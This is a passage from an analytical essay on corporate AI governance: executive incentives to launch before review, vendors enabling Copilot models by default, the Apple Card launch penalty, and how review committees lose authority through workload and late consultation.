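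Dataiku sells a platform for building and governing AI, so it benefits when executives worry about both results and control. In its CIO survey, 85% said gaps in traceability or explainability had delayed or stopped AI projects before production, a rare sign of doubts holding projects back. But the question combined delays with cancellations, and the survey did not record who had objected. A CIO may have held a project back personally because nobody could explain its output to the board.

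IBM's 2026 study of 2,000 senior technology executives, which CIO Dive summarises, found that four in five felt pressure from their chief executive to carry out AI transformations. Two-thirds of CIOs and chief technology officers said their companies held them accountable for AI systems that they did not fully control, and 70% of the executives said teams were deploying AI faster than IT could track. Being accountable for systems that others launched could lead technology chiefs to push past reviewers, but it could equally make them want reviewers who can stop those systems. The effect depends on whether the company blames them more for failures or for delays, which IBM's figures do not show.

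In Deloitte's second-quarter 2026 survey of 200 chief financial officers at North American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 59% said the biggest challenge in building AI governance was balancing pressure to deploy AI quickly with managing its risks. Asked who had the greatest responsibility for AI governance, 33% named the security chief, 19% named themselves, 8% named an AI governance committee and 0.5% (one person) named the chief risk officer. Finance chiefs may well bring their own priorities to AI governance. Their most common internal concern about AI was unpredictable or opaque costs (46%), well ahead of AI mistakes (25%).

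A survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton suggests that many leaders see governance as the obstacle, but its central question was ambiguous. It asked nearly 1,000 US business leaders to pick up to three organisational factors that made AI underperform or fail, and 46% picked "governance or compliance barriers", more than any other answer, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues*. An executive could pick that answer after a project waited four months for a committee, or after one collapsed following launch because nobody had checked it properly. Grant Thornton adopted the second reading in its press release, reporting that 46% thought AI underperforms "because controls and compliance aren't working". The word "barriers" fits the first reading better. Only 11% picked risk and compliance as the function that needed the most focus, and leaders who blamed failing controls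 would presumably have wanted more attention there.

Grant Thornton found that three in four boards had approved major AI investments, but only 52% had set clear expectations for AI governance.

Formal pay plans create less of this pressure than the polls imply. In Dataiku's survey, 85% of CIOs said their pay would depend on measurable AI outcomes. But *AI in Incentive Plans* (Haggerty) reports that the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer found AI in executive incentives at only 58 of the roughly 2,500 companies that filed proxy statements in 2026. Both findings can be right, because these annual disclosures to shareholders cover the pay of the chief executive and a few other top officers, and often leave out the CIO.

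Another consultancy, Mercer, examined 145 early filers from the S&P 500 and found that 14%, or about 20 companies, had an explicit AI measure in their annual bonus plans. Among financial companies the share was 25%. Pearl Meyer counted explicit AI measures at only 12% of its 58 companies, or about seven. Since Pearl Meyer's much larger sample should have included many of the same filers, the two consultancies must have defined "explicit" differently. The safest conclusion is that such measures are uncommon but more frequent at the largest companies.

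When companies tie executive pay to AI, Haggerty finds that most reward adoption and capability building rather than financial results. He warns that a deployment measure can reward executives for rolling out tools that hardly anyone uses. Batish and Gordon's *AI as a Performance Metric* describes a goal at the chipmaker Qorvo for exploring and deploying AI tools, which carried a 20% weight in its long-term incentive plan. The clothing company Ralph Lauren announced that AI measures would replace citizenship and sustainability measures in its executive bonus plan, and an industrial company in Haggerty's review replaced an environmental and social component with an AI adoption measure worth about 5%. A few plans also reward restraint. One company judges an executive partly on setting guidelines for AI use and managing its risks, and a financial services firm links pay to both governance and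 deployment milestones. Haggerty doesn't report the weights, but if the governance goal's weight is small, an executive at that firm who met only the deployment goal would lose little.

Ordinary financial targets probably matter more than AI-specific ones. *What Companies Reward*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that financial measures typically carry 70% to 75% of the weight in annual bonus plans that also use non-financial measures. An executive who expects AI to cut costs this year therefore loses money by waiting for review, even if the bonus plan never mentions AI.

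### Why a reasonable executive might launch too early

In an example with invented numbers, launching the retailer's chatbot before the lawyers finish their review carries a 5% chance of a $20 million loss in refunds, fines and lost customers. Waiting for the lawyers costs $0.5 million, mostly in wages for temporary call-centre staff, and removes that risk. The expected loss from launching early is 5% of $20 million, or $1 million. This is twice the cost of waiting, so the company should wait.

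The head of customer service, who is sponsoring the launch, would pay the whole $0.5 million for temporary staff out of her budget, but she would bear only part of the loss if the bot fails. The company would pay most of the bill, other departments would share the blame, and she may have changed jobs by then. If she bears a tenth of the loss, or $2 million, her expected loss is 5% of that, which is $0.1 million. Launching early then leaves her $0.4 million better off on average, so she can agree with the lawyers about the risk and still want to launch.

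| Chance of the $20 million loss | Company's expected loss | Best for the company | Sponsor's expected loss | Best for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.2 million | Launch | $0.02 million | Launch |
| 5% | $1 million | Wait | $0.1 million | Launch |
| 20% | $4 million | Wait | $0.4 million | Launch |
| 30% | $6 million | Wait | $0.6 million | Wait |

The company should wait whenever the chance of the loss is above 2.5%, because 2.5% of $20 million is $500,000, the cost of waiting. The sponsor will want to wait only when that chance is above 25%. Between those figures, she will want to go ahead when the company should wait, and better information about the risk won't resolve the conflict.

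An adoption mandate widens that gap. Suppose the chief executive has promised the board a chatbot by Christmas, and the sponsor would lose a promotion she values at $0.25 million if it were late. Delay now costs her $0.75 million, so she will want to wait only if the chance of the loss is above 37.5%, even though the chatbot is as dangerous as it was before.

Reviewers can have skewed incentives too. A lawyer who bears none of the cost of delay but would share the blame for a failure is better off holding the bot back, however small the risk. If the chance of failure is 1%, that would be a mistake for the company, because the delay would cost $0.5 million and avoid an expected loss of $0.2 million. The company will launch too many risky systems if the sponsor decides alone, and will wait too often if the lawyer does. Ideally, whoever settles their disagreement should bear the costs of both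 delay and failure.

The example also assumes that review works. If the lawyers would catch only half of the problems that lead to such a loss, waiting saves an expected $0.5 million, which is what it costs. If they would catch fewer, the sponsor is right not to wait. Tom Puthiyamadam, a managing partner at Grant Thornton, argues that central review bodies often become overwhelmed and turn into bottlenecks "that slow execution without reducing risk". He would set policy centrally and let trained reviewers in each division assess projects, with deeper review for riskier ones. That would reduce the cost of waiting in the example, but it could also leave each reviewer working for the executive who wants the launch.

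Nobody has measured what share of the losses from a failed launch executives bear, so the tenth in the example is a guess. The share is probably often small, because a bonus plan can pay out for a launch before its problems appear. Haggerty notes that annual plans emphasise near-term performance. Companies could raise the share by deferring part of the bonus or by charging losses to the unit that launched the system.

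### Are companies slowing down?

In 2026 some companies began to lose enthusiasm for AI use as a goal in itself, mainly because of the cost. Many AI providers charge by the token, a small unit of text or other data that a model processes, so a mandate to use more AI also increases spending. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) links the change in incentives to these costs.

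In July, EY (2026) reported on a poll of 534 senior US leaders. Among those whose organisations were investing in AI and using tools that consume tokens, 98% said that token use and its costs had made their organisation reconsider its approach. In this group, more said their organisation was considering a wider rollout because of these costs (37%) than a narrower one (15%), and more said it was speeding up (29%) than slowing down (15%). TechInformed also interprets the results as a reassessment, with no broad move toward narrower or slower rollouts.

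By December, EY (2026) was reporting that senior leaders put trust and control over data ahead of deployment speed. It found them willing to accept higher overheads and slower rollouts to protect proprietary data, govern autonomous systems and depend less on a single vendor. Most executives in EY's March poll had put speed first, but that poll covered only technology companies, so the two results don't establish a trend.

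Executives' actions are a better guide than their statements about what they would accept, and the evidence on those actions is mixed. In Dataiku's poll, 51% of chief executives said they had already delayed AI initiatives because of regulatory uncertainty, up from 37% a year earlier. But the share who were confident about deploying AI agents at scale fell from 41% to 31%, while 83% planned to have agents in full production in 2026. Many must therefore have been planning to deploy systems they were not confident in.

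Harm has not obviously slowed investment either. In EY's March poll, 45% of technology executives said their organisation had suffered a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past year because employees used unauthorised AI tools, yet technology leaders continued to expand their AI investment (EY, 2026). More than 78% said adoption was outrunning their ability to manage the risks, according to CIO Dive. Some of the new money went into security, the top spending priority, so these executives were trying to fix the problem without slowing down.

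In the other EY survey from December, covered by EconoTimes, only 6% of organisations had full controls over most or all of their agents. Its respondents came from a wider group than the US leaders who told EY that month that they would accept slower rollouts, so the surveys don't show the same people contradicting themselves. But if many large organisations had already slowed rollouts to gain control, that figure should be higher.

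Executives also misjudge their own future behaviour. In EY's 2025 poll, 35% of leaders whose organisations were investing in AI expected to be spending $10 million or more on it within a year, but in 2026 only 23% were. Their forecasts were too enthusiastic, and their promises of caution could be just as unreliable.

Even if costs did slow adoption, reviewers would benefit only indirectly. A finance chief who caps token spending can in effect stop a project, and a weaker push for adoption would make it easier for reviewers to ask for time. But a spending cap may not stop dangerous systems that cost little to run. The retailer's chatbot, for example, could misstate the returns policy to thousands of customers for very little money. Companies may also respond to high costs by building their own software with AI, which would add to reviewers' workload. EY found that 87% of leaders at organisations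 investing in AI had deployed or were piloting programmes to do this, and 72% said problems with such software were slowing progress. About a third named shadow IT, technology that staff set up without the IT department's approval, as one of the main barriers.

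## How do vendors get AI into a company past its reviewers?

Ordinary companies buy much of their AI from software vendors. Their reviewers usually get involved when a colleague proposes a purchase or a launch, but a vendor can change software the company already uses without an employee proposing it. Nobody then consults or overrules the reviewers, and often no employee has broken a rule by leaving them out.

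### AI added to software the company already has

Suppose the retailer's reviewers approved Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, partly because Microsoft ran the models behind it. In a notice to administrators, *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), Microsoft announced that models for Copilot could now run on OpenAI's own infrastructure, with OpenAI acting as a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on the vendor's behalf. A new control appeared on 9 July, switched off. If an eligible customer's administrators did nothing, Microsoft would switch it on fifteen days later. Berry (2026), who writes for the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, confirms that Microsoft did so.

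Before a company signs a contract, its privacy officer would normally ask who will handle its data. The retailer had already signed, so no new purchase triggered a review when the answer changed. Microsoft said its usual data protection commitments would cover the OpenAI-run models, "except as otherwise disclosed" in its documentation. A privacy officer would want to read those exceptions before the switch.

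Microsoft had made a similar change with Anthropic's models six months earlier. Customers previously had to opt in to them under Anthropic's own terms. From January 2026, Microsoft turned them on for most commercial customers, so staff could use them unless someone at the company decided against it. Microsoft left them off in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) countries, where companies still had to opt in. The models fell outside its EU Data Boundary, a commitment to keep European customers' data in the region.

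GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software code, went further with its coding assistant, also named Copilot. In November 2025 GitHub (2025) fixed an error so that when a company left a Copilot policy unconfigured, the policy stayed off in the company's divisions. Less than a year later, GitHub announced in *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) that new models would be on unless administrators opted out. Previously, administrators had to turn on each one. *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, a post by the AI consultancy Convective, describes a similar change for other Copilot features, including the policy on connecting Copilot to outside tools and data, which Convective would never leave to a default.

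| Change | Customers could refuse from | Date of switch | Time to act | What stayed off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models in Microsoft 365 Copilot | 8 December 2025 | 7 January 2026 | 30 days | EU, EFTA and UK customers |
| OpenAI-run models in Microsoft 365 Copilot | 9 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 15 days | Customers Microsoft did not class as eligible |
| New models in GitHub Copilot | 30 July 2026 | From 26 August 2026 | 4 weeks | Open-weight models, and models outside GitHub's data retention agreement |
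| New features in GitHub Copilot | 24 September 2026 | 22 October 2026 | 4 weeks | Features still in preview |

A committee that meets once a month has only an even chance of meeting during a 15-day window, and somebody would have to tell it about the change first. Microsoft and GitHub address these notices to IT administrators, who may regard a new model as a routine improvement. Only a person with Microsoft's global administrator role can change the Anthropic setting, so a reviewer who objects has to persuade that person. Microsoft also warns that some features may not work if the outside models are turned off.

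Default settings bypass reviewers mainly in companies that haven't decided what should happen to new AI features. GitHub lets administrators keep all new models off with a single setting, and it never changes a customer's explicit choice. Convective advises companies that have no review step for new AI features to keep them off and write down why. GitHub is considering making every customer decide, according to its *Global model policy generally available* (2026).

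A company can refuse an AI feature only if the vendor gives it a way to do so. GitHub turned on agent mode, in which Copilot carries out multi-step coding tasks, for all users before administrators had a policy setting to control it. When GitHub added the setting in November 2025, it made "enabled" the default to avoid disrupting people who already used the feature (GitHub, 2025). A reviewer who learned of agent mode that week could still have it turned off, but she would be taking a tool away from programmers instead of deciding whether they should have it.

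### Updates that change an approved system

A review covers a system only as it was when tested. The retailer's lawyers might spend November checking the chatbot's answers about returns, and the vendor could replace the underlying model in December. Nobody would file a new proposal because the bot's name and contract would stay the same, but it might now answer the same questions differently.

Some customers try to prevent unreviewed changes by contract. *Trust Imperative 5.0* (2026), a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) study of AI in government, draws on about 20 interviews with officials, regulators, vendors and other experts in ten countries. It describes a customer who wanted a guarantee that a platform's capabilities would stay the same for the whole contract, although the service depended on continuous releases. BCG considers the worry reasonable but the demand a poor fit for such a service.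 It recommends reassessing a system when its model or prompts change materially.

That advice works only if the vendor announces its changes and the review is quick enough to repeat. The customer controls how long the review takes. BCG reports that the government of New South Wales replaced a risk assessment that could take around 40 hours with a set of questions that gives a first answer in under 30 minutes. A reviewer using the questions could keep up with a vendor that updates often and save the longer tests for changes that matter.

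### Free pilots and deals made at the top

Buying software usually requires a purchase order, which procurement staff can hold until security, privacy and legal reviewers have signed off. A free pilot needs no purchase order. If a retailer's review process starts with procurement, a vendor could offer the customer service team a chatbot free for three months, and the reviewers might first hear of it when the team asks for money to keep it. By then the bot may have handled thousands of customers' data, and the team would lose a tool it relies on if the reviewers refused.

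It isn't clear how often this happens, but BCG's interviews suggest that reviewers can still delay a successful pilot. One public sector team tested an assistant that sorted enquiries and drafted replies, and the prototype performed well. The team then needed overlapping privacy, legal, procurement and executive approvals, and nobody could tell it who had the final say. The reviewers had plenty of power to delay the project, but they used it after the pilot, when the team had done most of the work. BCG would prefer a light review at the start, with few users and tightly controlled data, and a fuller one each time the system expands.

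Pilots can also help reviewers. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), an interview study, found that cities had to sign contracts with vendors before they could access AI systems behind paywalls. Reviewers there had to judge products they couldn't try. They would have learned more from a short trial on invented customer data than from the vendor's brochure.

Vendors can also sell directly to executives, which avoids review before the contract is signed. Reviewers are most useful at that stage, when the company can still walk away or ask for better terms. If a vendor persuades the retailer's chief executive over dinner and he signs, the committee is asked how to launch the chatbot rather than whether to buy it. The reviewers can still object, but the company would be paying for something it doesn't use. The study of US cities found that the cities hesitated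 to break existing contracts, a problem known as vendor lock-in. An executive who has announced the deal to his board has a further reason to go ahead.

### What reviewers cannot see in a bought system

If a bank builds its own lending model, its reviewers can read the code, examine the training data and rerun the tests. They usually can't do any of this with a system the bank buys, so they have to rely on trying it out and on what the vendor chooses to tell them.

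The developers of the underlying models now disclose less about them. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) cites Stanford's finding that developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. Large gaps remained in what they disclosed about training data, computing resources and effects after release.

The retailer's chatbot vendor may not know the answers either, since it probably rents its model from another company. BCG describes a platform provider that was asked for the training methodology of a model it had not trained, and for evidence that the model complied with laws specific to the customer's sector. BCG suggests that reviewers ask for material a provider can supply, such as security certifications, evaluation results and change logs. Some US local governments also ask AI vendors to fill in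 fact sheets about their products. The title of a 2026 study of these fact sheets, *Disclosure or Marketing*, reflects doubt about whether they inform buyers or promote the products.

A reviewer can make up for some of this by testing from outside. The retailer's lawyers can ask the chatbot 500 questions about returns and compare its answers with the shop's policy without seeing the training data. This would catch ordinary errors but reveal little about rare failures or what the vendor does with the conversations, so the retailer depends on the contract for those.

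Contract terms depend largely on the buyer's bargaining power. A procurement specialist in the study of US cities described negotiating over whether an AI vendor would cover the city if the city were sued for bias. Another city struggled to reach its vendor, then discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls. Banks have more leverage. They also have Federal Reserve guidance on models they buy, though it doesn't cover generative AI.

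### A large customer complains

Even one of the largest banks finds its vendors hard to control. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, chief information security officer of JPMorganChase, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers* about the security of software as a service, which runs on the vendor's computers and is used over the internet. Opet uses AI as an example and describes it as making the problem worse.

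Opet wrote that vendors often deliver software only in this form, which leaves customers "little choice" but to rely on a few large providers. Competition pushes those providers to release features before securing them. His example was an AI service that organises calendars by reading corporate email. Even if the service may need only "read only" access, an attacker who breaks into it can read the email. He also complained that vendors gain privileged access to customers' systems without clear consent, and that customers can't see which other companies their vendors depend on. Over three years, incidents at suppliers had forced the bank to isolate some of them. He asked vendors to give security at least as much priority as new products, and urged other customers to reject these integrations until something better was available.

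The most substantial response came from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which published the *SaaS Security Capability Framework (SSCF)*, a shared list of security controls for such software, in September 2025. Security leaders at the database company MongoDB and the consultancy GuidePoint Security led the work. In *Introducing the SaaS Security Capability Framework (SSCF) v1.0*, Skoutaris (2025) explains that customers' checks mostly examine the vendor as an organisation and miss the security settings inside each product, so a company can have hundreds of applications that look compliant on paper. The framework now comes with a questionnaire and implementation guidelines, but the Alliance is still urging companies to adopt it. Other replies read more like sales material. For example, Zafin, which sells software to banks, answered that its customers already hold their own encryption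 keys.

JPMorganChase can also put demands into its contracts. Its *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025), a log of changes to those demands, shows that suppliers must tell the bank before making any change that materially affects its services. In December 2025, the bank added a requirement that suppliers keep a list of the components in all their software. Such a list could show that a product includes a particular code library, but not what data trained its AI model. None of that year's changes dealt specifically with AI. The bank also dropped an explicit duty to notify it of fraud and threats, although suppliers must still report incidents that affect its data.

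Opet had also asked for secure default settings and more control for customers. Microsoft and GitHub have kept the customer controls, but their 2026 changes made the default settings allow more access. There is no sign in these products that the letter led vendors to ask customers before adding AI.

### The Apple Card and the price of delay

A partner can also pressure a company to launch a product that reviewers have examined. The Apple Card is a well-documented example. Goldman Sachs issued the credit card, Apple designed the customer-facing software, and their contract set a financial penalty for delay. The card was not an AI system, but a contract with an AI vendor or partner could include a similar penalty.

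CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) reports the findings of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. In December 2017, Apple and Goldman agreed on a target launch date of 1 March 2019 for their card, and Apple gained the right to seek $25 million for each 90-day delay that Goldman caused. On 16 August 2019, Goldman's board saw a presentation on an outside assessment of whether the card was ready. The presentation reported "no significant impediments to launch", but also that the system for handling disputed transactions was "not fully ready" because of technological issues. The card launched four days later.

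The CFPB found that Goldman then mishandled hundreds of thousands of disputes. In about 124,000 cases, Goldman missed the legal deadlines both for acknowledging the complaint and for telling the customer the outcome. In October 2024 the CFPB ordered Goldman to pay a $45 million penalty and at least $19.8 million to customers. It ordered Apple to pay $25 million, partly because Apple had failed to pass disputes on to Goldman. Neither company admitted or denied the findings, and both said they had already worked to help affected customers, according to ABC News' *Apple and Goldman Sachs must pay $89 million*. The CFPB ended its order against Apple in September 2025, and Apple has paid the penalty, according to the CFPB's *Apple Inc*.

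The launch came 172 days after the target date, eight days short of a second 90-day period. If Goldman was responsible for the whole delay, Apple may soon have been able to seek another $25 million. The CFPB's overview of the case doesn't say who caused the delay, whether Apple ever asked for the money, or whether Goldman's board considered it.

Still, a rough calculation shows how such a clause could matter. Suppose repairing the dispute system would have taken 90 days, cost Goldman $25 million under the clause and prevented the failure. Goldman eventually owed $64.8 million in penalty and redress. Counting only those amounts, waiting made financial sense if the chance of that outcome was above about 39% (25 divided by 64.8). Without the clause, a much smaller chance would have justified waiting. The calculation leaves out Goldman's repair costs, its lost reputation and the harm to customers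 that reviewers mainly exist to prevent.

Goldman's board heard about a serious defect and, in the same presentation, that nothing significant stood in the way of launching. Directors could reasonably believe they were following the advice rather than overruling a reviewer, and a board under pressure to launch would find the reassurance easier to act on than the warning. CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, a short summary of the order, mentions "warnings" to the board but leaves out the reassurance. The order now requires Goldman to submit a compliance plan at least 90 days before it offers a new credit card that it originates and services itself.

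### Who should have the last word?

Vendors can argue that their own safeguards are better than anything a small customer would build. A firm with 40 employees and one IT administrator cannot run adversarial tests on every new model. Microsoft evaluates the models it hosts, and outside providers may add safety evaluations of their own. When Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor, its own data protection terms replaced a separate contract with Anthropic, so a small customer has less to read and one company to hold responsible. GitHub left out open-weight models and those its data retention agreement doesn't cover, a precaution many administrators might not have taken. Some of BCG's interviewees also worried that slow approval pushes staff towards shadow AI, so keeping everything off can backfire.

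These are good reasons for a small firm to accept a vendor's safeguards, but weaker reasons to let the vendor decide when a new model starts handling the firm's work. Microsoft's evaluations can't show whether a model will follow the retailer's returns policy. Vendors also profit when customers use more AI, so they have a financial interest in the default they choose. If a vendor's central safeguard fails, it can fail for every customer at once, which is the concentration of risk that worried Opet.

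Wang describes a wider version of this disagreement, over whether a model's provider or the company using it should have final authority. The case for providers is that they see dangerous capabilities first. A retailer, for example, could not discover that a model helps people make biological weapons. Wang associates this view with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argued in June 2026 that frontier models should be tested and audited, and that release should be blocked or reversed if they fall short. The case for the company using the model is that it knows the circumstances and bears the consequences. If an AI agent is about to send a file to an outside law firm, the provider can't tell whether the company has approved that firm or whether the address is a personal account.

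Wang would have providers decide whether a model is safe to release and which dangerous capabilities to withhold, and have companies decide whether a particular action may go ahead. One objection is that companies vary greatly in competence, so a provider's uniform rules might protect people better. Wang answers that providers can set minimum safeguards, but no uniform rule can determine whether one bank's transfer complies with that bank's contracts and approvals. Among public frameworks, Wang finds that the EU's gives providers the largest role, while those of Singapore, Japan and the US standards agency NIST give more of the role to the organisations using AI. None gives providers sole authority over what companies do with AI. Wang works at a company and uses the argument to support a particular design for recording and approving agents' actions, but dividing authority this way is sensible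 even without that design.

The distinction between releasing a model to the world and deciding on a single action doesn't quite settle the cases in which vendors bypass reviewers, because switching on a new model inside a customer's existing software is neither. With default-on settings, the vendor makes that choice unless the customer objects. If authority should go to whoever bears the consequences, the choice belongs to the customer, who already bears them under UK consumer law. Many of the technology chiefs in IBM's study also answer for systems they don't fully control.

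Vendors could keep their central safeguards and return the choice to customers by asking each one, at sign-up, whether new models should arrive switched on or off. GitHub is considering a similar approach. A small firm could still choose "on" and rely on the vendor's testing. At the retailer, reviewers could be consulted on the choice before the next model arrived.

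## How can a committee lose authority while its charter stays the same?

A vendor's default setting can bring AI into the retailer without its reviewers knowing. Reviewers can also lose authority over the systems that do reach them, even if the charter is unchanged and no executive overrules them. This can happen when proposals multiply, when teams ask for a review a week before launch, or when the executive who wants a system becomes the person who accepts its risks. Managers can defend most of these changes as sensible administration.

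Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from interviews with people who review AI at technology companies, under titles such as "responsible AI" or "AI ethics". *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of this work, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of them mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than building AI. That count shows how often researchers heard the complaint, but not how many companies it applies to. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments, so hardly any could test what causes reviewers to lose influence. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, part of a company that sells AI and has its own review process, though their conclusions are not favorable to the industry.

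The same review also describes progress. Studies from 2023 onwards report more specialised roles, more steering committees and more companies that set risk thresholds an AI tool must meet before deployment. Formal authority has therefore probably grown at many companies, although reviewers still complained of too little staff, time and support from management.

### When a committee relies on the proposer

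Aghion and Tirole's model shows how a committee can follow its charter and still leave the decisions to others. In the model, a boss with the right to decide learns enough about the possible projects to judge them with probability E. If she does, she makes her own choice. Otherwise she follows her subordinate, provided he knows enough to propose something. Aghion and Tirole write her expected payoff as:

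E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of informing herself

B is the profit from the project she would choose herself, and e is the probability that the subordinate is informed. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely their interests agree. If α is 0.5, she can expect half of B from the project he prefers.

E is the chance that the retailer's committee understands a proposal well enough to judge it independently. A charter gives the committee the right to decide but doesn't determine E. If E falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the proposing teams in effect make 80% of the decisions instead of 20%, though the committee still signs every one. In the model, E falls when the boss has more subordinates to supervise, because each extra bit of attention takes her more effort than the last.

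Aghion and Tirole see a benefit in this too. A subordinate works harder to find good projects when his boss is less likely to overrule him, and they show that the most profitable arrangement always leaves the boss somewhat overloaded. A chief executive could defend an overstretched AI committee on the same grounds. But the boss's profit doesn't include harm to people outside the company unless the company ends up paying for it, and much of what AI reviewers look for is harm of that kind.

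The model also assumes that an uninformed boss would rather accept her subordinate's project than do nothing. This assumption fits a choice between two marketing campaigns better than a decision about a lending model that might break the law. Aghion and Tirole note that if some projects would lose money, an uninformed boss can still use her formal authority by withholding approval until her subordinate gives her verifiable evidence that rules those projects out. The model therefore doesn't justify approving a dangerous system because the committee had no time to examine it.

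### More proposals than reviewers can examine

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of a growing workload. Suppose the retailer's reviewers can examine 12 systems a month, 10% of proposals are harmful, and a review catches 80% of the harmful ones it covers. Systems that nobody reviews go live.

| Per month | 12 proposals, all reviewed | 60 proposals, 12 chosen at random | 60 proposals, 12 chosen by triage |
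|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals | 1.2 | 6 | 6 |
| Harmful proposals reviewed | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Harmful systems caught | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.2 |
| Harmful systems missed | 0.24 | 5.04 | 2.8 |

With 12 proposals a month, the reviewers miss 0.24 harmful systems, or about one every four months. If an adoption drive raises the number of proposals to 60 and the reviewers choose 12 at random to review, they miss about five a month. E for a harmful system falls from 0.8 to 0.16. Yet the committee's report to the board would still show 12 reviews and about one harmful system stopped.

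Triage by risk tier helps a good deal. If it sends two-thirds of the harmful proposals to review, the reviewers catch 3.2 and miss 2.8, which is still nearly twelve times as many misses as before the rush. They would also look stricter because, leaving false alarms aside, they would object to 27% of the systems they examined instead of 8%. A chief executive in a hurry could mistake this better sorting for obstruction.

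The company could instead make every proposal wait its turn, but the queue would then grow by 48 proposals a month and hold a year's work after three months. Or the reviewers could give each of the 60 proposals a fifth of the usual time. These short reviews beat random selection if they catch more than 16% of harmful systems, but they beat triage only if they catch more than 53%.

Many companies seem to choose the short review. Deng and colleagues report that reviewers often work within timelines and budgets set by product teams. They cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which unreasonable deadlines led to superficial checks for bias. Many studies describe severely understaffed teams, partly because companies assign engineers to product work first. In several, reviewers feared that their process was turning into box-ticking.

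A manager can also respond to a small review team by not consulting it. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly ethics workers at technology companies. They also spoke to a director at one large company who worked outside ethics and said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He explained that small teams could not keep auditing every product and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He said he had never noticed an ethical problem around a launch, though academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. He was probably right about the fairness team's capacity, but his solution left him to decide whether the team ever saw his products.

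Layoffs have the same effect as extra proposals. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports on interviews conducted between February and July 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Several lost their jobs before or after the interviews. One said that the company had laid off a senior full-time ethics employee and informally asked the interviewee to continue some of the work as a volunteer. In the illustration, a layoff that cut capacity from 12 reviews a month to six would triple the number of harmful systems missed, from 0.24 to 0.72, even if the number of proposals stayed the same.

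Organisations that mainly use AI may have even less capacity. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026), a review of AI in hospitals, found that most lack the infrastructure and trained staff to govern it. It cites a study in which 65% of hospitals used predictive models and 44% assessed bias, with higher rates at larger and more profitable hospitals. This suggests that many hospitals used models without checking them for bias, though the study does not show that a shortage of reviewers was the reason.

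*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a start-up where a single AI governance officer had been translating legal requirements for engineers and asking for their attention while they prepared launches. After a 90-minute workshop on governance, seven of eight participants agreed that governance competed with product improvements for time and resources. Colleagues now understood the officer's work better, but the workshop added no staff, and the officer was still the one responsible for compliance.

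Strong independence doesn't remove the problem either. *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* (2026) reports interviews with the heads of ten secretariats serving health research ethics committees in Tanzania. One said that independence let the committee enforce deadlines, but that AI studies were complex and its checklists gave limited guidance. Another said that AI studies often caused backlogs because the office had few staff, especially when outside reviewers were unavailable. These committees judge research proposals, so they are only an analogy for a corporate review team, but they have the formal standing that many company reviewers want.

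AI itself adds to the workload. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), based on 16 interviews at 12 companies, reports that human review becomes harder to scale as AI generates more output. The companies' remedies only partly solved the problem. The researchers recruited through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew AI well, so companies with less experience may be further behind.

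### Consultation after the system is built

A committee may have time to read every proposal but receive each one too late to change it. Interviewees told Ali and colleagues that product teams often consulted them after training a model and shortly before deploying it, which led to a scramble if the reviewers found a problem. The interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage. One thought early involvement would remove most of product teams' anger about delays.

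Late consultation also changes what reviewers ask for. One reviewer interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues said that in the vast majority of cases, product teams thought about responsible AI at the very end of development. The reviewer therefore concentrated on fixes that were still possible and seldom recommended bigger ones, such as collecting new data. Counts of how often executives override reviewers don't include recommendations that reviewers hold back.

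A few months' notice isn't enough if the launch date can't move. An applied scientist was asked to help reduce the problems in a major product three months before it shipped, and summarised the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures, but it had apparently already ruled out a delay.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an approaching deadline weakens a boss's control even if she can still say no. While she investigates, she loses the profit from launching, which is a larger share of the total when the product has a short commercial life. She therefore checks less, and if she trusts her subordinate enough, she approves without checking. A subordinate whose project serves him better than the company may gain by proposing it late, when she will check it less. A boss who understands this could treat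 a late proposal as a warning sign and examine it more closely.

The interviews don't show product teams using this tactic deliberately. Ali and colleagues suggest it happens because ethics and product work follow separate routines. Late consultation may also be getting less common. Deng and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which teams looked for bias in their training data while still defining the problem. But a team that does its own early checks may still call in the reviewers late, and be more confident that the reviewers will find nothing.

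### How a risky use ends up in a lower tier

Triage improved the results in the illustration only because it sorted the proposals fairly well. In practice, whoever assigns the risk tier often depends on the proposing team's description. If teams understated the risks so much that only one of the six harmful proposals got a full review, the reviewers would catch 0.8 a month, fewer than if they had picked proposals at random.

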